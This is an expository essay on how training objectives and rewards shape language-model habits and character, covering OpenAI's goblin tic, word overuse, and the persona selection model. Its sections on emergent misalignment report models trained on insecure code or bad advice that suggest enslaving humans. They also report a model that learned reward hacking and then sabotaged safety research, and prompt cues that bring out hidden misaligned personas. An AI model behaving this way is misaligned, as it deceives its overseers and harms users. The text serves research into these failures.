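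All these models began with next-token pretraining, and many of them can complete a couplet, but they do so differently. Gemma-3-27B carries the rhyme information forward to the line break, while Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B retrieve it from the last word of the first line. Claude 3.5 Haiku can represent particular rhyming words before the second line begins, whereas Gemma-2-2B arrived at "habit" only at the point where the word was due. Like the equal-loss models discussed earlier, these models show that the objective can reward a result without determining how a network produces it. The models differ in size, architecture and training data, and the studies do not establish which of these differences matters. Training several copies of one network on the same text, changing only the random seed, would show whether the method can vary without any of those differences.

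## How a reward signal made ChatGPT mention goblins

From late 2025, ChatGPT increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward the company used in post-training. OpenAI is reporting on its own product and gives percentages without the underlying counts, so outsiders can't check most of the account. It is still useful, because the investigators had to tell several possible causes apart.

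### The investigation

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Since GPT-5.1's launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

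A larger rise came with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which responses mentioned the creatures. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which added instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message. The instructions for the "Nerdy" personality were to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The average number of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high with Nerdy as without it.

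This uneven spread counted against the idea that the model had picked up an internet trend. If people online had started writing about goblins more, the word should have become more common under every personality, and Nerdy's share of the mentions should have been closer to 2.5%. The argument isn't conclusive, since a trend among nerdy writers might appear mainly under a nerdy prompt. The prompt also calls for playful language, which could explain part of the difference.

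Mentions of goblins had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training that taught its models to follow personality instructions. Investigators used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, it tended to give the responses with either word a higher score.

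Comparing responses to the same task rules out the possibility that goblins were associated with high scores only because they appeared more often in tasks that generally scored well, such as requests for fantasy stories. But the comparison doesn't show that the word itself earned the extra reward, because the responses with goblins may have been more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the response again would test this, but OpenAI reports no such test. In either case, training would make goblins more common, because it raises the probability of the whole response, including words that merely accompany whatever earned the reward.

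A third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy prompt, although OpenAI had applied the Nerdy reward only to responses with it. The investigators tracked both kinds of response during training and found that creature mentions grew by nearly the same relative proportion in each. For example, if mentions rose from 1% to 4% of responses with the prompt, they might rise from 0.01% to 0.04% without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from responses with the prompt to those without it. A separate cause that affected both would produce the same growth, so this conclusion also depends on the audit of the rewards. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would be a more direct test, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

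### How a modest reward can multiply a word

In the formula for the optimum under reward, β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. An extra reward of β multiplies the odds of a response by e, or about 2.7, and an extra reward of 3β multiplies them by e³, or about 20. Suppose one response in 1,000 mentions a goblin before this training. If such responses earn an extra reward of β, their optimal share is 2.7 in 1,000. With 3β it is about 20 in 1,000, and with 5β about 129.

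OpenAI published neither its reward sizes nor its value of β, so these figures are not estimates for ChatGPT, but they show that a noticeable habit doesn't require a large reward. An advantage of about β would be enough to produce the 175% rise after GPT-5.1, which is a factor of 2.75.

Pretraining taught the model the word "goblin" and its playful associations. It must also have taught the model to use goblins in metaphors at least occasionally, because reward can only multiply a probability that is already above zero. But a model that matched its corpus would mention goblins about as often as people do in similar contexts, so the next-token objective doesn't explain the increase.

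OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Once a model has the habit, some of the responses it writes during reinforcement learning contain the word "goblin". Developers reuse such responses for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to produce the word. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". The investigators also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

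The same formula shows how this reuse could compound. Suppose each new model starts by reproducing the previous model's frequencies, and training then adds the same extra reward of β. After three rounds, the odds of a goblin grow by a factor of 2.7³, or about 20, as much as under a single reward of 3β. The penalty for moving away from the reference model does not prevent this, because the reference model changes each round. Without the reward, reuse would tend to preserve the habit at its existing rate, unless developers chose examples that favoured it. OpenAI does not say how much of the growth came from the loop.

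### What removing the personality and the reward did

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. If Nerdy's former users then saw "goblin" as often as everyone else, the retirement alone would have cut mentions of the word by about two-thirds. Retiring the personality removed its prompt but did not change what the model had learned. The drop therefore confirms that the prompt brought out the habit, but it is little evidence of how the model acquired it.

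GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality after its release, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit no longer depended on the prompt. OpenAI had removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data by then, but it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. As a stopgap, it added an instruction to Codex that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for creatures clearly relevant to the user's question (quoted in Willison, 2026).

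OpenAI has published no measurements from a model trained without the reward, so the evidence that the reward caused the goblin mentions comes from the audit and the parallel growth in mentions. A later model that didn't mention goblins would not show how much the reward had contributed, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data at the same time.

### Why creatures, and why everywhere?

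OpenAI says it unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors with creatures, but it doesn't explain why these metaphors scored well. It doesn't describe the scoring criteria or say whether people or an automated judge applied them. A judge looking for playfulness might treat a creature metaphor as an easy sign of it. That would fit the Nerdy prompt, but it wouldn't explain why the model came to use goblins and pigeons instead of, say, dragons and owls.

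OpenAI notes that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a behaviour will stay within the condition that produced it, but this doesn't explain why the goblin mentions spread so evenly beyond the prompt. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the question in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, using two small open models and supervised fine-tuning instead of reward. They trained the models on responses that all mentioned goblins, always with the same system prompt, and then counted goblin mentions under that prompt and others.

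When the training prompt was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt. The rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher under it than under other prompts. The habit spread widely to other prompts when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". Qwen3-4B then mentioned goblins in 56.0% of responses under the training prompt and 39.4% under other prompts.

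Earlier training also affected how often the model mentioned goblins. The table gives the share of responses that did, averaged over three persona prompts, which assign the model a character.

| Goblin training | Under the persona prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With the persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with the persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

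Training only with a persona prompt left goblins almost absent under other prompts. When the same training followed training without a system prompt, it raised the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. Something similar may have happened with ChatGPT. If reused examples had already given the model a slight tendency to mention goblins under ordinary prompts, the Nerdy reward could have strengthened that tendency everywhere. This is a conjecture, because OpenAI doesn't say which prompts accompanied the reused examples. The experiment also trained only on examples with goblins, which is much cruder than giving some responses a higher reward.

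In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, Zhao and colleagues found that a reward could produce this kind of spread. A model that learned to cheat on coding tests under one prompt cheated about as often under others, including one that forbade cheating. They attribute differences in how far a behavior spreads to how closely the character a prompt evokes resembles the model's default one.

They also reduced goblin mentions under other prompts by penalising any change in how the model responds without a system prompt. When they added this penalty to the "helpful assistant" training, Qwen3-4B's rate of goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while its rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61.0%.

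### "Delve", em dashes and stock phrases

For most word habits, nobody has published an audit of the rewards. Researchers instead compare model text with human text, which can show that a model overuses a word. They also compare a base model with its tuned version, which helps show when the overuse began.

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", that had suddenly become more common in biomedical abstracts and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than human authors did. They found little sign that the training data were responsible. The words were far rarer in scientific preprints, news text and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's abstracts. They also weren't especially common in any national variety of English, although some commentators had suggested that "delve" came from raters who spoke Nigerian English. These tests are indirect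 because OpenAI has not disclosed ChatGPT's training text.

A follow-up by Juzek and Ward (2025), *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared the base and tuned versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Each version was given the first half of each of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 and continued it. The tuned version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, and the base version used it 0.6 times. For "underscore", the figures were 124.9 and 4.3. The tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and 813 of those were also more frequent in its output than in the real second halves, which suggests that the overuse comes from post-training.

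To test whether human preferences could be responsible, the researchers asked people to choose between two abstracts with the same content and similar length, one of them richer in words the tuned model favoured. Over 4,039 choices, people picked the richer version 52.4% of the time. Training can magnify even this slight preference. In a standard method of turning choices into rewards, the difference in reward is the log of the odds, here ln(52.4/47.6), or 0.096. If β is 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the richer version by about 2.6.

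However, this preference doesn't account for every word. When the richer abstract contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, people chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time. The tuned Llama had also undergone supervised fine-tuning, which Juzek and Ward consider an unlikely cause. The goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data are a reason to take that explanation more seriously.

The evidence on em dashes also points to post-training, but less directly. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, had twelve tuned models write essays on everyday topics. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, GPT-5.4 used 1.4 and two Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2, ranging from 0.3 to 17.1. If the companies pretrain on similar text, differences this large must mostly come from later training, but they don't publish enough about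 their data to confirm that.

Freeburg argues that models first pick up the tendency to use em dashes in pretraining. Much web text uses markdown, a notation in which dashes and other symbols mark headings, lists and breaks, and a model might carry the habit of marking boundaries into prose. In a very small test of this idea, a base Llama model used four em dashes in 8,186 words, and its tuned version used none in 9,241. The base model's rate is well below the human average, so it isn't evidence of overuse, and the dashes could have come from ordinary prose in the corpus. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) leaves open whether models learn the habit from professionally edited text, from rewards for setting ideas apart clearly, or from both.

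Less is known about the causes of stock phrases. *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, a review by Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression that is only weakly connected to what the situation calls for. Their examples include routine praise, repeated summaries and formulaic contrasts. They found few comparable measurements for the newest models. The best evidence about causes concerns agreement with the user, which often comes with stock praise. In a study by Sharma and colleagues that the review cites, responses that matched a user's stated view often received higher preference ratings.

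Automated preferences can also change a model's wording. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), Qwen3-4B scored 11.51 on a measure of repeated phrases before reward training. Training on an automated judge's scores raised this to 13.58, apparently because the judge gave little weight to repetition. The resulting model also inserted stray non-English tokens into its stories. A different scheme, which compared pairs of responses and introduced the training material in stages, lowered the repetition score to 7.52. Both schemes started from the same pretrained model, so the difference between 13.58 and 7.52 came from the reward training.

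## The Assistant's character, and why narrow training can change it broadly

The goblin habit remained a verbal tic, but narrow training can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. When Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, it also began to give hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, including suggestions that AI should enslave humans.

One explanation is that such training changes which character the model simulates. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, set out this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, or personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The Assistant's traits then largely determine how products such as Claude behave.

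Marks and colleagues credit the idea to several earlier writers, including Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous author janus in 2022, Murray Shanahan and colleagues in 2023, and the blogger nostalgebraist in 2025. Their own contribution was to name the theory, collect the evidence for it and ask how much of a model's behaviour it covers.

### Why a text predictor simulates characters

Suppose half the restaurant reviewers in a corpus are generous and half are harsh. After "The food was", generous reviewers write "good" 90% of the time and "bad" 10% of the time, and harsh reviewers do the reverse. A model that infers the type of reviewer from the earlier sentences can achieve an average loss of 0.325 nats on the next word, compared with at least 0.693 nats for a model that doesn't use this information.

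Continuing a story well can require a model to keep track of what each character wants and knows. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story completed by a base model, in which Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job.

Any large and varied corpus of human writing contains many recognisable kinds of speaker, so a model with near-minimal loss on it has to make predictions that depend on who is speaking. The characters a model can simulate depend on its training data. For example, a corpus of text from before 1931 contains no chatbots and no Terminator.

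A base model can serve as a rough assistant if a developer writes the user's question into a transcript of a conversation between a person and an AI assistant and has the model continue it. In 2021, Askell and colleagues made this work better by putting fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the question. Post-training makes the helpful character the default, so the samples are no longer needed.

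In the formal version of the persona selection model, a base model has a probability distribution over possible Assistants, some helpful, some rude and some manipulative. Each training example, with a prompt x and a reply y, then serves as evidence about which character c is speaking:

p(c | x, y) ∝ p(y | x, c) · p(c)

When a model is trained on a reply, characters that would probably have given that reply become more probable, and the others less so. The claim is that gradient descent has roughly this effect, not that it literally calculates these probabilities.

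Under the theory, post-training can teach new skills, such as the syntax for calling a software tool, and the Assistant can vary between contexts. The theory doesn't settle whether the character explains everything a model does.

On this account, the objective explains why models simulate characters, the data determine which characters are available, and post-training determines which one answers the user. To explain why training on code affects conversation, we must also assume that the network uses a shared representation of a trait such as malice across many situations, so that strengthening it in one strengthens it in others. The loss doesn't require this, because a model could represent malice in programmers and malice in advisers separately and predict the corpus equally well.

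### Insecure code and hostile answers

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant's reply included a security flaw that the user had not requested and the assistant did not mention. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

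In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe two control datasets that helped isolate the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment. The second control is more informative because the model learned to write the same flawed code as it did from the original dataset.

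The effect also occurs with training data other than code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight datasets caused broad misalignment, but the matching datasets of correct advice did not. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

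*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) paired nearly all its harmful datasets with controls that had the same prompts and format, and training on the controls had little effect. The exception was a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model, which became noticeably more misaligned after training on secure code. The secure-code control was also the only one whose prompts differed from those of its harmful counterpart, so training on code in general may explain part of the effect there.

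### What flawed code implies about its author

To see how the persona account predicts both of Betley and colleagues' results, suppose a model starts with three possible Assistants: one honest and competent, one careless and one malicious. When asked for ordinary code, they add a security flaw 0.1%, 30% and 90% of the time respectively. The table shows how the probability of each Assistant changes as the model trains on examples that contain an unrequested flaw.

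| Character | Before training | After one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and competent | 98% | 9.8% | 0.02% |
| Careless | 1.5% | 45.1% | 25.0% |
| Malicious | 0.5% | 45.1% | 75.0% |

The malicious character also gives hostile answers to other questions, so those answers become more common too. But if the user has asked for vulnerable code, all three characters would supply it about equally often. The examples are then almost no evidence of which character is speaking, so the probabilities barely change.

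Training on insecure code can make a malicious Assistant more likely even if most insecure code comes from careless programmers. In this example, if careless programmers added flaws as often as malicious ones, the malicious character's probability would still rise from 0.5% to about 25%, because the honest character would lose nearly all of its probability. Carelessness also explains the training data poorly, since a careless programmer would sometimes write safe code and these replies are always insecure.

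But nobody has measured these probabilities in a real model, and depending on their values, the theory predicts anything from a slight effect to a very large one. If Betley and colleagues had found no misalignment, a supporter of the theory could have said that training had mainly made a careless character more probable. Their result is therefore consistent with the theory but not a demanding test of it.

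Other experiments are harder to explain by such adjustments. Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it went on to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states. A nineteenth-century speaker would use those names and give that number of states, whereas malice cannot explain the result. They also trained a model to respond like the good Terminator from the second film. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, the setting of the first film, the model behaved like the evil Terminator from that film.

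### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

If the context of a reply determines what it implies about the speaker, developers should be able to prevent a trait from spreading by asking for it during training, a method called inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish" and the test prompts did not, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

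They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the prompts of the insecure-code dataset. When tested without that instruction, the trained model still wrote insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions. A prompt that described the model's code as often containing a subtle error also reduced misaligned answers, but a similar prompt that mentioned only writing code did not.

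Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the theory, reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Claude did not express this desire when it was explicitly asked to cheat during training. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

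Tan and colleagues suggest a mechanism that doesn't depend on characters. The training loss pushes up the score of each correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the prompt raises p from 0.01 to 0.95, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.05, so training puts less pressure on the model's general behaviour to change. This mechanism explains the Spanish example as well as the malicious one. Inoculation prompting is therefore consistent with the persona account but isn't evidence for it over a more general account based on surprise.

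A simple version of the persona account does not easily explain one of Tan and colleagues' results. One dataset contained only unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, yet training on it caused some misalignment, while training on popular tastes did not. The "malicious, evil assistant" prompt reduced this misalignment too. Tan and colleagues propose that the model treats odd tastes as a sign of malice, but they inferred this from the result.

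Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation can leave a model misaligned under particular prompts. They trained GPT-4.1 on the dataset in which users ask for insecure code for legitimate purposes. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions resembled requests for teaching materials. A model trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to questions with the same wording. GPT-4o showed little of this effect, with a rate of 0.3%.

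The 7.1% is a problem for the explanation that a request removes the evidence of malice. If the request removed all of it, a prompt with the same legitimate purpose should not bring out malice. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on a dataset with 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models almost never gave their name as Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did with the training instruction. Many also did so under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The models seem to have linked the character to the prompt's wording as well as its meaning.

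Diluting bad data has a similar result. When 20% of GPT-4o's fine-tuning examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful replies, the model appeared well aligned on the usual questions. But when researchers used the system prompt to request answers formatted as a Python string, 22.3% were misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues conclude that models learn conditional personas, which appear when the prompt contains certain cues. The persona selection model allows the Assistant to vary with context, so it is consistent with this conclusion, but it does not predict which cues will matter.

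### Persona features inside the network

If the persona account is correct and fine-tuning strengthens an existing character, researchers should also find a pattern in the network's internal activity that represents this character and becomes more active after fine-tuning. Altering that pattern should change the model's behaviour.

Wang and colleagues looked for such patterns in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a model's activity into features, most of which are inactive at any moment. They trained it on activity recorded while the model processed pretraining text. Then they compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had increased most. They added each of these separately to the original model's activity and identified the ten that produced misalignment most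 strongly.

The most effective feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and to prompts that try to make a chatbot adopt an unrestrained character. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

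The proposed explanation is that a toxic or sarcastic character makes bad advice more probable, so strengthening that character lowers the loss on the fine-tuning examples. The character's other habits then appear in unrelated conversations. Separate changes for each kind of bad advice could also lower the loss, so the explanation depends on the shared feature being easier for training to use.

Reinforcement learning provides further evidence for this. Fine-tuning examples written by another model could carry traces of that model's bad behaviour, but a reward is only a number. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers, it also became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, a version without safety training referred to itself as ChatGPT before the reinforcement learning and sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona afterwards.

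The change is also easy to reverse. After a model was trained on insecure code, further training on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. This reversal makes more sense if fine-tuning strengthened an existing character than if it built a large set of new harmful habits, though other shallow changes could be just as reversible.

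Bad training also weakens good characters. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features whose activity fell most after the same bad-advice training. The feature that fell most represents plain explanatory text and is normally most active where the assistant's reply begins. Restoring that feature's activity brought every misaligned model's misalignment score below 1% without making the answers incoherent.

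*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to four open models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice made 17% to 35% of the models' answers misaligned. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned version of Gemma 3 27B raised the rate to 62%. Randomly chosen features from the same pool almost never had such an effect, so disturbing the network does not by itself explain the misalignment. However, only about 20% of the features the researchers had picked as promising worked, and how much a feature had changed in fine-tuning did not predict how well it worked.

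Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the text that most activated these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful power. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had generated from the same material did. The stories may have had less effect because they are evidence about their villains rather than about the Assistant, which gives the answers in the generated data. The researchers could not tell whether this or the model-generated phrasing explained the difference.

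Other work suggests that such patterns exist before post-training. Marks and colleagues cite a study by Lu and colleagues that found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how strongly the model acts as an assistant. The same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers could detect emotional content as accurately from the internal activity of base models as from that of instruction-tuned ones. Marks and colleagues caution that patterns from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, this research would overstate how much models reuse the patterns they learned in pretraining.

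### Learning a character from descriptions

A character's traits can also come from statements about it. In an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, the training text contained many paraphrases of the claim that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but no examples of it doing so. When a prompt told the trained model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. Next-token training on the statements rewards a model for completing them, not for giving German replies to users, so the model must have used what it had learned about Pangolin when simulating the character.

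Changing what the data imply about a behaviour can also stop misalignment from spreading. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on reward hacking, which is getting a high score by cheating on a task. Normally, learning to cheat made the model broadly misaligned. When the researchers first trained it on documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour, the broader misalignment disappeared. This result supports the persona account more directly than the original insecure-code result does, because the experiment changed the proposed link between the narrow behaviour and the rest of the character.

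Stories about AI may have a similar influence. Marks and colleagues report an informal test in which they began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", the goal of a well-known imaginary AI that takes over the world. The researchers consider it extremely implausible that post-training had rewarded this goal.

They also cite Tice and colleagues, who increased the amount of pretraining text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI and found that the resulting assistants changed in the same direction. But post-training still matters. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a model that received text about a desirable persona from the start of pretraining scored 52.1% on a test of its values, while an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the difference between the two models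 appeared only after post-training.

Assistants sometimes describe themselves as human, which Marks and colleagues attribute to the number of human characters in the training data. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology" when asked why humans crave sugar. This is weak evidence for a simulated person, since articles about diet use the same phrases and a model could reproduce them without simulating anyone. Another Claude model, which was running a vending-machine business, provided stronger evidence when it told a customer that it would deliver products in person and that it was "wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie". No article would contain that reply, but a human shopkeeper might say something like it.

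### Whether anything lies behind the character

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the only source of goals in a model. At one extreme is the view that the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only when this serves them. People often illustrate this view with a shoggoth, an alien creature that wears a friendly mask. At the other extreme is the view that the network is a neutral simulator, like an operating system that runs a program, and that every goal belongs to a character it simulates.

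An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing characters. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could simulate a knowledgeable character who lies about the Olympics. Or, for those questions only, it could switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case, the model as a whole is deceptive although neither character lies, so examining the characters for dishonesty would not reveal the deception.

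How a model behaves outside the chat format is some evidence on these views. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual markers of a conversation, it continued the text as part of a data file for a programming notebook, as a base model might. If the network had strong aims of its own, we might expect signs of them here, though it could also have aims that rarely show.

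A second test counts against the strict simulator view. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user promised to flip a coin to decide which of two tasks to give Claude Sonnet 4.5: a probability problem, which Claude models tend to prefer, or a request to plan a mass poisoning. The message stopped just before the result, so the model was predicting the user's words, not the Assistant's. It assigned a probability of 88% to "heads", which led to the probability problem, and 1% to "tails". Across 50 variations, it consistently favoured the result that led to the preferred task, while its base model usually gave the two results nearly equal probability.

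A pure predictor of what users write should have no such preference. The result could mean that the network itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences, that the Assistant's traits carry over to other characters, or that the model now simulates stories in which the Assistant tends to get what it wants. All three explanations predict the same bias, so the experiment cannot show which is correct.

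Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without human characters to imitate. Networks that start from random parameters can learn to play chess at a superhuman level from reward alone. If developers use reinforcement learning to train language models for long enough on tasks unlike anything in human writing, the models might behave in ways that no character in the training data did.

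Marks and colleagues reply that a network with a large stock of characters can adapt one more easily than it can build new behaviour from nothing. They compare this to evolution, which adapted one ancestral forelimb for many uses. The o3-mini result fits their argument, since reinforcement learning brought out a recognisable "bad boy" persona. But a bat's wing and a whale's flipper both came from that forelimb, and neither works much like it. An Assistant could likewise start as a human-like character and change so much that the theory stops being useful, because knowledge of human characters would no longer help to predict its behaviour.

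The evidence on how much post-training adds is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in pretraining data, and another in which small models appeared to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Their impression, which they do not support with measurements, is that the theory did not become less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training. They think it could plausibly become much less useful in future.

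### Tests of the account in 2026

Emergent misalignment is less universal than the first results suggested. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein that found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, mostly at the largest sizes. It also notes that models trained on each of Tice and colleagues' four pretraining mixtures, including the mixture that produced the best-behaved assistant, still became emergently misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. More examples of good AI in the pretraining data may improve an assistant's usual character without protecting it from later training.

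*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and found that models with better initial alignment tended to deteriorate more when trained on insecure code. On a persona account, this may be because these models started with a more definite Assistant character. A simpler explanation would also fit the pattern: some models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that fine-tuning damages a model's general ability to simulate characters, in addition to replacing one character with another. They first confirmed the misalignment in four large models by using another model to score their answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

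| Model | Original | Trained on secure code | Trained on insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The Qwen models also became less aligned after training on secure code, so part of their decline was not specific to insecure code.

Costa and Vicente then had each model answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different people. The original GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating on the scale 19% of the time, compared with 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly as the same person. The measure of consistency fell on average by 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code, so most of this loss came from fine-tuning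 in general.

General knowledge did not detectably decline, and GPT-4o still followed simple instructions perfectly, so broad damage to the model is not a good explanation for the extreme ratings. After Qwen3-235B was trained on insecure code, its internal activity also varied in fewer ways across 1,000 personas. Narrow training could both make the Assistant darker and make the model worse at simulating other characters, but the persona selection model by itself predicts only the change in the Assistant.

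Costa and Vicente also cite a study by Li and colleagues in which prompting a model to play an evil character produced a different pattern of harmful answers than emergent misalignment did. The fine-tuned models may therefore not be playing a general villain. Wang and colleagues had already found that different bad datasets led to different mixtures of bad behaviour, none of which matched the effect of any single persona feature. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether it will account for all of the language model's behaviour.

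Researchers already knew much of the evidence for the theory when Marks and colleagues wrote it down. A more demanding test would predict new results. Researchers could measure how strongly a base model associates various narrow behaviours with malice, then fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each behaviour. If the theory is right, the behaviours most strongly associated with malice should cause the most misalignment elsewhere.

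## The claim that a model is "just" predicting the next token

Some critics think next-token training settles whether a language model can think at all. In June 2025, the journalist Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all", and that they write by making statistical guesses about which word comes next. Kelsey Piper, who quotes him in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), complains that newspapers love to print this claim. Written out in full, the argument is:

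1. Developers train language models to predict the next token.
2. Language models output tokens, one after another.
3. Therefore, predicting tokens is all that language models do.
4. A system that only predicts tokens does not reason, understand or mean anything by its words.
5. Therefore, language models do not reason, understand or mean anything by their words.

The first two statements are true, at least of base models, but the words "all" and "only" are ambiguous. If a system that only predicts tokens may use any method to predict them, statement 3 is true of a base model, but statement 4 needs support, because reasoning could be one of those methods. If "only" means that the system predicts without reasoning or understanding, statement 4 is true by definition, but statement 3 no longer follows from the first two.

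Some people accept that models are next-token predictors without the dismissal that "just" implies. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) quotes Murray Shanahan as a proponent of the next-token-predictor description, which he calls "an engineering fact". He finds it noteworthy that next-token prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has not seen before.

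### The redescription fallacy

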